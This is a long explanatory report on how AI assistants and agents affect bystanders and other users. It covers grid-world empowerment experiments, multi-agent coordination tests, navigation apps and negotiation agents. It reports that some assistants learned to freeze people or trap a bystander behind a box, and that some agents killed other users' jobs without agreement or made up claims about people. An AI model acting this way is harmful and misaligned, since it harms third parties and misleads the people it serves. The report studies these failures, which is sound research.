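An assistant with a body can end up standing on the bystander's goal. Its objective gives that tile no special value, so it may stop there because the tile is out of the user's way. This is the worst tile for the bystander to lose, but the empowerment score gives it no extra weight, so the score can understate the harm.

The assistant can also create a bottleneck. In the hand-designed room, it pushed a box to the right, which gave the user more space but shut the bystander in the hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The assistant never pulled the box back afterwards, although it could have.

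Freezing, which immobilizes people, is the most direct method. The assistant's objective included only the user's empowerment. During training, the use of freezing, the user's empowerment and the bystander's loss rose together.

In the remaining cases, the bystander is stuck in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves them there while it helps the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, but the bystander has no fewer options than they would without an assistant.

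### Choosing the reference policy

Philosophers disagree about whether leaving someone in a bad position can count as harming them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) argues that failing to make a person better off is not enough to count as harm. In one example, Batman keeps golf clubs that he could have given to Robin. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. But Batman may harm a waiter by not tipping, because waiters can normally expect a tip. The paper's definition compares what happened with a default, and it accepts that reasonable people can disagree about what the default should be.

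On this view, the bystander in the corner has a complaint only if they could expect the assistant to free them. A patient might reasonably expect this of a hospital's robot even while it is helping someone else, but a hotel guest would hardly expect it of another guest's private robot.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) regards having to pick a comparison as an advantage, since no single default suits every situation. A claim about harm is incomplete unless it includes what the action is compared with. On this view, the 27 percent rate means that in 27 percent of the environments, the bystander did worse than they would have with a random assistant.

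A random assistant has some merit as a reference because it has the same body and powers as the trained one, so comparing the two isolates what training changed. But nobody would deploy a random assistant, and the damage it does grows with its powers. The invented figures below, in total bits over an episode, show how much the choice of reference can matter.

| Situation | No assistant | Random assistant | Trained assistant | Loss against random | Loss against none |
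|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander starts trapped and stays trapped | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Assistant pushes a box into the hallway | 20 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Assistant can freeze people but rarely does | 20 | 13 | 16 | −3 | 4 |

If the comparison were with no assistant instead of a random one, trapped bystanders would no longer count as losses. Some others would start to count, because a bystander who is better off than under a random assistant may still be worse off than before the assistant arrived. The rate for the empowerment-maximizing assistant that could freeze people might well rise above 27 percent. For assistants that couldn't freeze people, the rates could rise or fall, depending on how many of the losses involved a bystander left trapped in a corner.

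Even successful and considerate help might then count against the assistant. Without help, the user stays shut in and takes up no space elsewhere. Once free, the user walks around a very small shared floor, which alone can reduce the bystander's options. It would be odd to say that the bystander was entitled to have the user confined, though some people would blame the assistant for the reduction.

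The bystander's loss in the hallway doesn't seem to come from using a random assistant as the baseline. The researchers also tested an assistant that did nothing in that room. With either the idle or the random assistant, the bystander had more empowerment and more reward than the user. The bystander's position got worse as the assistant learned to help the user. An idle assistant isn't quite the same as no assistant, though, because its body still occupies a tile.

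Researchers trying to prevent side effects from AI agents have faced the same choice for years. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) distinguishes an inaction baseline, which is the state of the world if the agent had never acted, from a stepwise baseline, which compares acting with not acting at each moment. If an agent breaks a vase, the inaction baseline penalizes it for as long as the vase stays broken, while the stepwise baseline penalizes it once. In the hallway, the stepwise baseline would count pushing the box as a harm but ignore every later step in which the assistant could have pulled it back.

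The inaction baseline has its own flaw. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), it can lead an agent to collect its reward and then undo its work, because this brings the world closer to how it would have been had the agent done nothing. An assistant penalized for departing from this baseline might let the user out and later box them in again. Yang and colleagues use their reference only to measure harm, so it can't create this incentive unless someone puts it into the assistant's objective.

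Doing nothing can also cause harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that an agent isn't penalized for damage that inaction would also cause, and suggests that for a car, following the road would be a better baseline than doing nothing. The same problem arises in an office calendar if the manager's assistant set up a recurring reservation last year. The assistant keeps taking the room every Monday without doing anything further, and a stepwise comparison with inaction would show no new harm this week.

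Comparing a person's position with a life without AI also becomes harder over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who increasingly follows an AI adviser, and measures the loss against what that person could have achieved at the start without one. Oberman acknowledges that this baseline stays fixed while people's unassisted skills fade with disuse. The person in the model is a user, but a bystander's alternatives can disappear too. If a restaurant stops answering the phone because most bookings now come from agents, nobody can go back to booking there as they did before assistants, so a "no assistant" baseline no longer describes an available option.

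Oberman also objects to using empowerment for this kind of subtraction. A measure of loss should give how much less the person attains than they could have, and a difference in bits of influence doesn't give that.

The right reference depends on the decision someone has to make. A hospital deciding whether to admit patients' private assistants needs to know how other patients would fare without them. A developer who wants to know whether another policy could have helped the user equally with less harm to others should use the least harmful policy that gives the user the same benefit as the reference. By that standard, all of the loss in the hallway counts, since the assistant could have avoided it. Yang and colleagues report that their assistants often chose actions that harmed the bystander even when reversible or mutually beneficial ones were available. They also found that adding the bystander's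 empowerment to the assistant's objective protected the bystander but reduced the user's reward.

### From the grid to real environments

Three players take up 12 percent of a 25-tile floor before the walls and boxes are in place. They get in one another's way far more than people would in most buildings, and a single box can close the only passage. The researchers say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck. Many real environments have one, such as a restaurant's few tables at eight o'clock, but the study doesn't test whether assistants behave the same way there. The paper mentions an office calendar and a coding assistant only as illustrations, and leaves environments without physical space to future work.

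The three-step horizon is short even for this grid, so the score can miss a box that blocks a route further ahead. Short tests can also miss behavior that appears only in longer interactions. In an example that Oberman solves exactly, the best policy for an adviser seeking approval builds up the person's reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen.

The bystanders never change how they behave. Yang and colleagues call them adaptive because they plan routes towards their goals, but they can't learn to keep away from the assistant, ask the user to call it off or get an assistant of their own. A real colleague who found every room taken would probably speak to the manager within a week. Such reactions could make real losses smaller than the simulated ones. They could also make losses harder to see, because people who arrange their day around somebody else's assistant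 may no longer run into it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* models people who can respond to what the AI system has done so far, but it is a theoretical paper and leaves the empirical tests to a companion study.

Other work from 2026 has mostly built on related ideas without rerunning the experiments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite the finding, but their proofs cover an assistant with only one person to help. They describe this as the base case for a theory of several people with separate private goals, which doesn't exist yet. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) studies groups of agents that each maximize either their own empowerment or that of one specified partner. Agents maximizing their own empowerment choose actions as if the others will do nothing, whereas the calculation in Disempower-Grid assumes that the others move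 at random. *Who's in Charge?* provides evidence from 1.5 million real conversations, but it concerns the assistant's own users rather than bystanders.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much outcomes reveal about what a person was trying to get, which might help someone look for bystander losses outside a simulation. An analyst can calculate this limit from records of how often people achieve their goals and how many possible goals each outcome satisfies.

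Suppose a colleague uses one of four meeting rooms each week and is equally likely to want any of them. If they get the room they want 90 percent of the time, the outcomes carry at least 1.37 bits of information about their wishes. If this rate falls to 40 percent after the manager gets an assistant, the minimum drops to 0.08 bits. At 25 percent, the rate expected by chance, it is zero. The colleague still uses a room every week, so a record of who used which room would not reveal the loss. An analyst would also need to know which room the colleague wanted, and most booking systems don't store requests they didn't grant.

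## What happens when every user has an assistant

The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' simulated grid could not get assistants of their own. In an office, a colleague who keeps losing the ten o'clock meeting room to the manager's assistant could sign up for one too. This may not restore what the colleague lost, and it can leave both the colleague and the manager worse off than when neither had an assistant.

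### A game with one appointment

Two people want the same clinic appointment, which is worth 10 to either of them. An assistant costs 3 and always books faster than a person. If neither person has an assistant, or both do, each has an even chance of getting it. The table shows one person's average gain.

| | The other has no assistant | The other has an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5 | 0 |
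| Assistant | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

If only one person adopts an assistant, that person goes from 5 to 7 and the other drops to 0. The other person can then go from 0 to 2 by adopting one too. Each person gains 2 by adopting, whatever the other does, so both adopt and end up with 2 instead of 5. The clinic still sees one of them, picked by chance as before, but together they have spent 6 on assistants. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

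The outcome is the same at any cost below 5, although users lose less when the cost is lower. At a cost of 1, each person ends up with 4, and free assistants put them back at 5. Part of the users' loss is income for the company that sells the assistant, since it collects the subscription fees, but nobody gains the hours that users spend setting an assistant up and checking its work.

If a third person is involved who can't get an assistant, each of the three averages 3.33 before anyone adopts one. Once the other two adopt assistants, they get 2 each and the third person gets nothing. Ticket bots race one another in much the same way, at the expense of fans who buy by hand.

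The game leaves out convenience, the reason many people want an assistant. If booking by hand takes time and patience worth 4, each of the two original players nets only 1 without an assistant and 2 when both have one, so both are better off adopting one. The waste is what people pay for a head start that others cancel by paying for one too.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

In the game, the assistants work perfectly and someone always gets the appointment, but real agents often leave part of a shared resource unused. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in 77 scenarios where several users' requests competed for something limited but left room for compromise. In one arrangement, a single agent, called a *coordinator*, acted for every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. Current models can easily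 handle each request on its own, so poor results point to trouble working together.

The study used up to five models in each of four environments. These results are for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order.

| What the users share | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
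| A queue for merging code before a release | Value merged, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| A group food order or a joint booking | One user's special request honored | About twice the teams' rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

In the computing environment, 4 to 16 researchers leave AI jobs to run overnight on a shared allowance of tokens. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the allowance was 100 million, so their agents had to decide which jobs to drop. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also used more of the allowance on jobs that never finished. Agents without a message channel did even worse, achieving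 7 percent of the best possible value for Opus 5 and 2 percent for Sonnet 5.

GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did.

Developers in the merge queue had to get their fixes tested on one or two shared machines before a deadline. The coordinator almost always merged the more valuable fix first, but the teams did so for only 19 to 49 percent of pairs, which is no better than chance.

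At the full clinic, an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone with a routine appointment. The score counts this as a success only if the person moved gets a new appointment, so it also measures the effect on a bystander. When patients gave all their information in one call, three models' teams came within four points of the coordinator. When the facts arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's team scored 57 percent, compared with the coordinator's 93. Missing information explains only part of the gap. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5's team failed a patient whose facts were spread over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. Opus 5's agents tended to book a later day instead of moving anyone, while Sonnet 5's offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

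The group orders failed in a more mundane way. One user might want only a side dish, or need to eat early because of medication. Someone sent this request to the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of team episodes, but it reached that agent's working context before the agent committed to the order in only 47 to 67 percent. Agents also made at least one edit that went against the request in 65 to 77 percent of episodes, depending on the model. In more than half of the Claude teams' episodes, an agent made a claim about a person that nothing available to it supported. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish that these edits and fabrications caused the poor results. They also used Claude Opus 5, one of the two models whose teams made these claims, to identify the fabrications, and didn't check its judgments against human ones.

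### What fixed the teams

For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. Teams of every size did better with a lead. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In the merge queue, teams reached 97 percent of the best possible value once every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead announced which fix to drop.

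The clinic's agents mostly needed firmer instructions not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, success rose from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator didn't have the extra instructions.

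A lead made no difference to the group orders. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped more. In reruns of episodes that had failed, Opus 5's teams honored the request 73 percent of the time with this block and 46 percent without it. So separate agents can work well together, but each of these fixes needs somebody with authority over the shared system or over everyone's agents. The manager and the colleague in the office might have such a person, but strangers trying to book the same restaurant don't.

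### Waste and taking

These results mix two kinds of loss. When an agent never acts, or uses tokens on a job that doesn't finish, its user loses and nobody gains. But when an agent kills another user's job to make room for its own user's, one user gains what the other loses, and the total may even go up. Episodes with such interference mostly scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so a high group score can hide the kind of loss that matters most to a bystander.

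A coordinator would drop some of the same jobs, since the allowance can't cover them all. But it would have heard from the people whose jobs it drops and would be acting for them too, while an agent that kills a stranger's job has instructions only from its own user. How the coordinator should weigh the interests of the people it acts for is a separate question.

Because the percentages compare the agents with a coordinator, they also don't show that users would have done better with no agents at all. A researcher whose agent finishes a third of the work overnight may still be glad to have it. Each scenario allowed a reasonable compromise, so the agents had little reason to be ruthless. Most of the measured gap therefore looks like waste, which better design can reduce without making anyone worse off.

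### The same forecast for everyone

Agents can crowd one another without exchanging messages. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commuted every day by one of two identical roads. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters using it. Each commute would therefore take 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all chose the same road.

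When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, they split fairly evenly and their trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and might crowd that road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96 percent of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently expecting the others to leave it, and this continued for 100 rounds. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone.

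Warning only some of the agents shortened the average trip, whereas warning all of them lengthened it. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw only the previous day's travel times, the average was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. The five warned agents stayed away from the tipped road, which offset the others' tendency to rush to it. Warning everyone did harm because all the agents reacted in the same way.

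Groups of 20 people given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. Some habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it. Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents and gave them all the warning.

| Agents among 20 commuters | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
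| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | about 96 | about 96 |

With 15 agents on one road and 5 people on the other, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, close to what happened. The people noticed that one road was fast and stayed on it, without needing to know what the agents were doing. The unassisted commuters benefited because the agents crowded onto the other road. The experiment was a game and its agents had no users, but if they had, those users would have had the slower commute.

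The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering lowered its average with the warning to 70 to 75 minutes. But agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged about 92 minutes, so newer models and more reasoning don't reliably prevent the problem. The prompts told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged second-guessing.

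### How a better route can lengthen the trip

The agents on the crowded road were making a mistake, but drivers can also end up with longer trips when they all pick the fastest route they know. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) named one version of this the *informational Braess' paradox*, in which only some drivers learn about additional roads, and those drivers' own trips take longer after everyone has adjusted. It extends Dietrich Braess's older result that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down.

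One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. The road names and units here are invented, but the proportions are theirs. Drivers going from a suburb to the center can take the motorway all the way or go through a junction. They can reach the junction by a bridge or a lane, and continue from it by the high street or the ring road.

| Road | Travel time in minutes, with x thousand cars |
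|---|---|
| Motorway | 10x |
| Bridge | 5x |
| Lane | 7.5 + 10x |
| High street | 13.3x |
| Ring road | 20 |

A group of 3,250 drivers uses an app that doesn't yet list the bridge. They know the motorway, the lane and the high street. Another 1,000 drivers have no app and know the motorway, the bridge and the ring road. At first 2,500 app users take the motorway and 750 go by the lane and the high street, while the other group uses the bridge and the ring road. Every trip takes 25 minutes.

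Then the app adds the bridge. Its users leave the lane because the bridge is faster, and some leave the motorway as well. The bridge fills up, which slows the 1,000 drivers without the app who depended on it, so they move to the motorway. When the traffic settles, 1,500 app users take the bridge and the high street, which takes them 7.5 + 20 = 27.5 minutes. The other 1,750 share the motorway with those 1,000 drivers, and with 2,750 cars on it, the motorway also takes 27.5 minutes. Going back to the lane wouldn't help anyone, because the high street is now so busy that the old route takes 27.5 minutes even with the lane empty.

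Everyone has lost 2.5 minutes, including the people the new information was supposed to help. No driver is making a mistake, because none would gain by ignoring the bridge alone. They could get the 2.5 minutes back only if many of them ignored it together.

Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that the paradox is impossible only in networks made of sections joined end to end, where every route through a section includes at least one road that no other route through it uses. Several separate roads side by side would qualify. Few real road networks do, so the researchers conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. But for all other networks, they proved only that *some* combination of travel times produces the paradox. Finding out how often real travel times do requires evidence from traffic.

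### Navigation apps and residential streets

Navigation apps are a good test case because millions of people already follow them, and the apps also affect those who aren't traveling. The Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) described how apps such as Waze sent drivers off congested freeways and through the steep side streets of Sherman Oaks. Many commuters liked the result, but residents of the once-quiet streets had to live with the traffic.

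British statistics once seemed to show the same thing on a national scale. Reid (2020), in *‘Rat-running’ increases on residential UK streets as experts blame satnav apps*, reported that traffic on London's quiet C roads had doubled since 2008. The Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* (2022) has since revised the underlying figures, cutting the estimated growth in traffic on Britain's minor roads between 2009 and 2019 from 26 percent to 10 percent. The revised estimates show no growth in London, with 8.0 billion vehicle miles in both years. The earlier growth estimates were too high partly because the 2009 sample contained more quiet roads than the 2019 sample.

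The revision removes the best-known piece of evidence against the apps, at least for London as a whole. But it doesn't show that the apps are harmless, because the figures cover all drivers, whether or not they use an app, and a total can stay flat while some streets become much busier.

Simulations can isolate the apps' effect, but their results differ on where the traffic goes. For *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) requested real routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services for trips in Florence, Milan and Rome, then varied the share of simulated drivers who followed them. As adoption rose, traffic concentrated on the main roads, the opposite of what residents of Sherman Oaks complained about. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on highways and major arteries rose from 18 percent with no adoption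 to 36 percent with full adoption.

*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) modeled the San Francisco Bay Area and found plenty of spillover. In the morning peak, rerouting added traffic to 440 kilometers of local road that ended up congested, including 110 kilometers of new congestion. The results may differ because the Italian study used routes based on typical traffic for the time of day, while the Bay Area model rerouted cars as jams formed, which is when side streets look most attractive.

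Where an app sends diverted cars matters a lot to the people who live there. Kashner and Ross (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Traffic Externalities*, estimated from Boston house prices that moving a home from a fairly quiet street (the 25th percentile for traffic) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) lowers its value by 20 percent. Adding the same number of car trips to the busier street lowers it by only another 2.7 percent. If the streets have similar numbers of homes, an app that diverts cars from a busy road to a quiet one therefore probably costs residents of the quiet street far more than it saves those on the busy one. The median household would pay about $3.50 to avoid one additional car trip a month past its door, but a tenth of households would pay $32 or more.

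Drivers mostly seem to benefit from navigation apps when few of them use one, and sometimes the benefit lasts as adoption grows. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which navigation cut travel times by 6.5 percent on average. In their own heavy-traffic simulations, they measured emissions, which rise with congestion. Emissions fell at low adoption in all three cities they simulated, but results at higher adoption varied. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by around 20 percent when everyone followed them. In Rome, the benefit of Bing Maps peaked at 20 percent adoption, and at higher levels emissions rose to as much as 9 percent above the level with no app. The researchers suggest the cities differed because the apps sent Rome's drivers to roads that were already full, while the roads the apps favored in Milan had spare capacity.

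Even TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel consumption into account, showed the same pattern as the others. Improving each trip separately doesn't guarantee a good combined result. Google Research has tested routing that considers the combined result in ten American cities. For six months it switched between the ordinary Google Maps algorithm and one that steered some trips away from chosen congested stretches, onto alternatives with similar travel times and types of road. Speeds on the congested stretches rose by a median of about 2 percent. The gain is small, but only a small fraction of trips were redirected, and the requirement for similar roads should give side streets some protection.

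### How much room is enough

If the clinic in the first game opens a second appointment, the two people no longer have to race. Both get 10 without an assistant, and paying 3 for a fast one would gain them nothing. With several places to go, however, there can be enough capacity overall but too little where the agents choose to go.

In a second study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. One server could process six jobs and the other two. After the agents saw a record proving that the larger server was working again, nearly all of them chose it in four of the five models tested. Six jobs went through and the smaller server went unused. If each agent had chosen at random, with the best possible odds, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on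 average.

Telling two of the models how many agents were still competing didn't fix this. Giving each agent a different random number helped in two models, even though the prompt didn't say what the number was for. Completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol did worse than with no number and Gemini did only slightly better. As with the two roads, the agents needed a reason to behave differently from one another.

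Ezaki and colleagues give a formula for the number of jobs lost when every agent picks the same server. With n jobs waiting, h rounds left, and capacities a for the server everyone picks and b for the other, the loss is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

The first term is the number of jobs both servers could finish together, and the second is the number the favorite can finish alone. The difference is 8 − 6 = 2 jobs in the basic setting, 6 − 6 = 0 with only six jobs waiting, and 9 − 9 = 0 with a second round. Claude Haiku 5.5 matched these predictions in every test. With eight jobs and one round, two jobs would still fail even though the two servers together would have exactly enough room. So crowding does no harm when the favorite option can take everyone, or when those it turns away have time to try again.

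In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) concludes that the ratio of a resource's capacity to the number of agents determines whether sophistication helps or harms. Seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They could see how many had asked in recent rounds but not the capacity. When the resource could serve less than about half the agents, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than simple agents did. When it could serve more than about 60 percent, these groups hardly ever overloaded it.

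The comparison favors the simple agents under scarcity because they requested access at random at a rate set to match the capacity, which in effect gave them information that the learning agents lacked. The near-perfect record under abundance partly reflects unused places, at least for the agents that formed groups, since only three or four of them tended to ask even when there was room for more.

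Johnson also reports that when the resource had room for only one agent, agents inclined to trust their model's forecast won 84 percent of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 92 percent. The rules reward agents that stay away in an overloaded round, so most of these wins probably came from giving up on the resource rather than from taking it before someone else could, as a user does when getting the last appointment.

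Bystanders are most at risk when a scarce resource goes to whoever is fastest and they have no alternative, as happened to the third person in the appointment game. The people on the two-road commute could use an empty road, and they ended up better off. Users face more risk as more people get similar assistants, because each user loses their head start and the assistants tend to make the same choice at the same time.

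Johnson points out that a planner can know the ratio of capacity to population before any agent ships. This seems right for charging stations and a fixed number of cars, but the ratio is harder to know for clinics and restaurants, where demand may grow once assistants take over the effort of asking.

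## Negotiation agents: who gains and who pays

The other party to a negotiation can refuse a deal, unlike residents of a quiet street, who can't refuse the traffic that a navigation app sends past their homes. This should limit the harm a negotiation agent does. But someone with a weak agent may accept worse terms than a stronger agent would have obtained, and the right to refuse doesn't protect anyone outside the deal.

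Firms already use AI agents to negotiate supplier contracts, as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), software can let a firm bargain with suppliers it could not afford to negotiate with one by one. Both gains and systematic errors then multiply across many contracts.

### Haggling over a sofa

Suppose a seller would accept anything above $100 for a sofa, and a buyer would pay up to $200. Any price in between gives them a combined gain of $100. At $150, each gains $50. If the buyer's agent gets the price down to $120, the buyer gains $80 and the seller $20. The total is the same, so the agent has only moved $30 from the seller to the buyer.

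The agent could instead ask whether the seller delivers. Delivery would save the buyer the $40 van and cost the seller $10 in fuel and time. At $165 including delivery, the buyer gains $75 and the seller $55. This raises the total gain from $100 to $130, and both do better than at $150 without delivery. But if the buyer's agent won't go above $120 and the seller's agent won't go below $130, there is no sale and the whole $100 surplus is lost.

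The sale can also prevent some later deals and make others possible. Suppose a student downstairs has just sent the seller an offer of $130 and would go up to $145. If the buyer's agent closes at $120 before the seller reads the message, the student loses the chance to buy. But the seller may now have enough money for a desk that another neighbor is selling.

The student's offer also affects the seller's bargaining position. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of negotiation agents based on business-school exercises, measures each party's surplus against the best alternative it has if the talks fail. Once the seller has read the student's message, the seller's best alternative is worth $130, and the seller's agent can turn down anything lower.

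### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiation agents with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents, also based on Claude, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting them.

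Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same employees. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know this until the end. The deals in one of the all-Opus markets were real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

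| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| People who preferred their Opus results | 17 of 28 | 0.345 |

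The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the first three results are statistically significant. In a narrower comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, for example, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

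A few dollars mattered in this market, where the median price was $12. In the real market, people bought and sold 2.7 items each on average. At that rate, someone who used the weaker model for both buying and selling would lose about $14, more than the price of a typical item. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities in the first place.

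When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap probably overstates how much a weaker agent costs the buyer, because the two averages don't cover the same goods. For the same item, the estimated cost is $2.45, as shown in the table. Anthropic's article gives no significance test for the $5.55 gap.

Stronger agents may have completed more deals by finding trades that nobody else would have made, or by getting to trades before other agents did. The totals suggest at least some of the latter. In the real market, each person took part in 5.4 deals on average. If Haiku users had each made two fewer, with no effect on anyone else, a mixed market would have closed about 150 deals. The four markets closed 782 deals altogether, 186 of them in the first all-Opus market. If the two mixed markets had closed only 300 of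 the remaining 596, the second all-Opus market would have closed almost 300. More likely, the mixed markets were about as busy as the others, and Opus agents made some deals that Haiku users would otherwise have had.

People rated the deals as almost equally fair whichever model had represented them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weaker evidence because only 28 people had each model once in the mixed markets, and at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to be significant. Still, the participants could see their results from all four markets when they answered. An ordinary customer has nothing to compare a deal with, so would find a disadvantage even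 harder to notice.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. The number of deals is also an imperfect measure of what people gained, since one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic published a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap*, in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

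The book market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, and less because of how they traded. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. When two people go home with books they would both rather have swapped, they are both worse off and nobody else benefits.

### Price talks between unequal agents

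In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models in simulated sales of cars, electronics and real estate. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The agents could negotiate only the price, so any discount reduced the seller's profit by the same amount. Nine models played both roles against one another and against copies of themselves.

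OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer as both buyer and seller, and the much older GPT-3.5 was the weakest. Among six versions of Qwen2.5, the larger ones got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers.

To estimate the losses from mismatched agents, the researchers recorded the prices that two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, agreed on, then replaced one side with a weaker model. They compared only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so that differences in which sales went through couldn't distort the prices. Weaker sellers conceded substantially more to a strong buyer than a strong seller did.

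The choice of seller's agent mattered more than the choice of buyer's agent. The average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was selling, and by 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was buying. Project Deal found similar effects on both sides, so the imbalance may come from the design of this experiment, in which the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent always had to make the first offer.

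Selling agents that held out for a good price sometimes lost the sale. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per completed sale but completed relatively few. GPT-4.1 accepted a lower profit rate, closed more sales and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. When an agent holds out too long, its user loses a profitable sale and the buyer loses the purchase.

Agents also made obvious mistakes. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. Others kept negotiating without reaching an agreement. Buyers' agents with large budgets tended to settle early, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price, while those with smaller budgets got significantly larger discounts on the same products. A user who authorizes more spending to be safe may therefore pay more.

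### The person behind the agent

Two users with the same model can still get different results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, which then negotiated for them. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, even though software had replaced each person's nerve and patience.

The researchers also matched each agent with different counterparties, to separate the effect of its instructions from the effect of whom it faced. Some people's agents did consistently better than others'. Who had written the instructions mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. The writers' gender and personality helped predict the results, even though the agents had no access to either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people.

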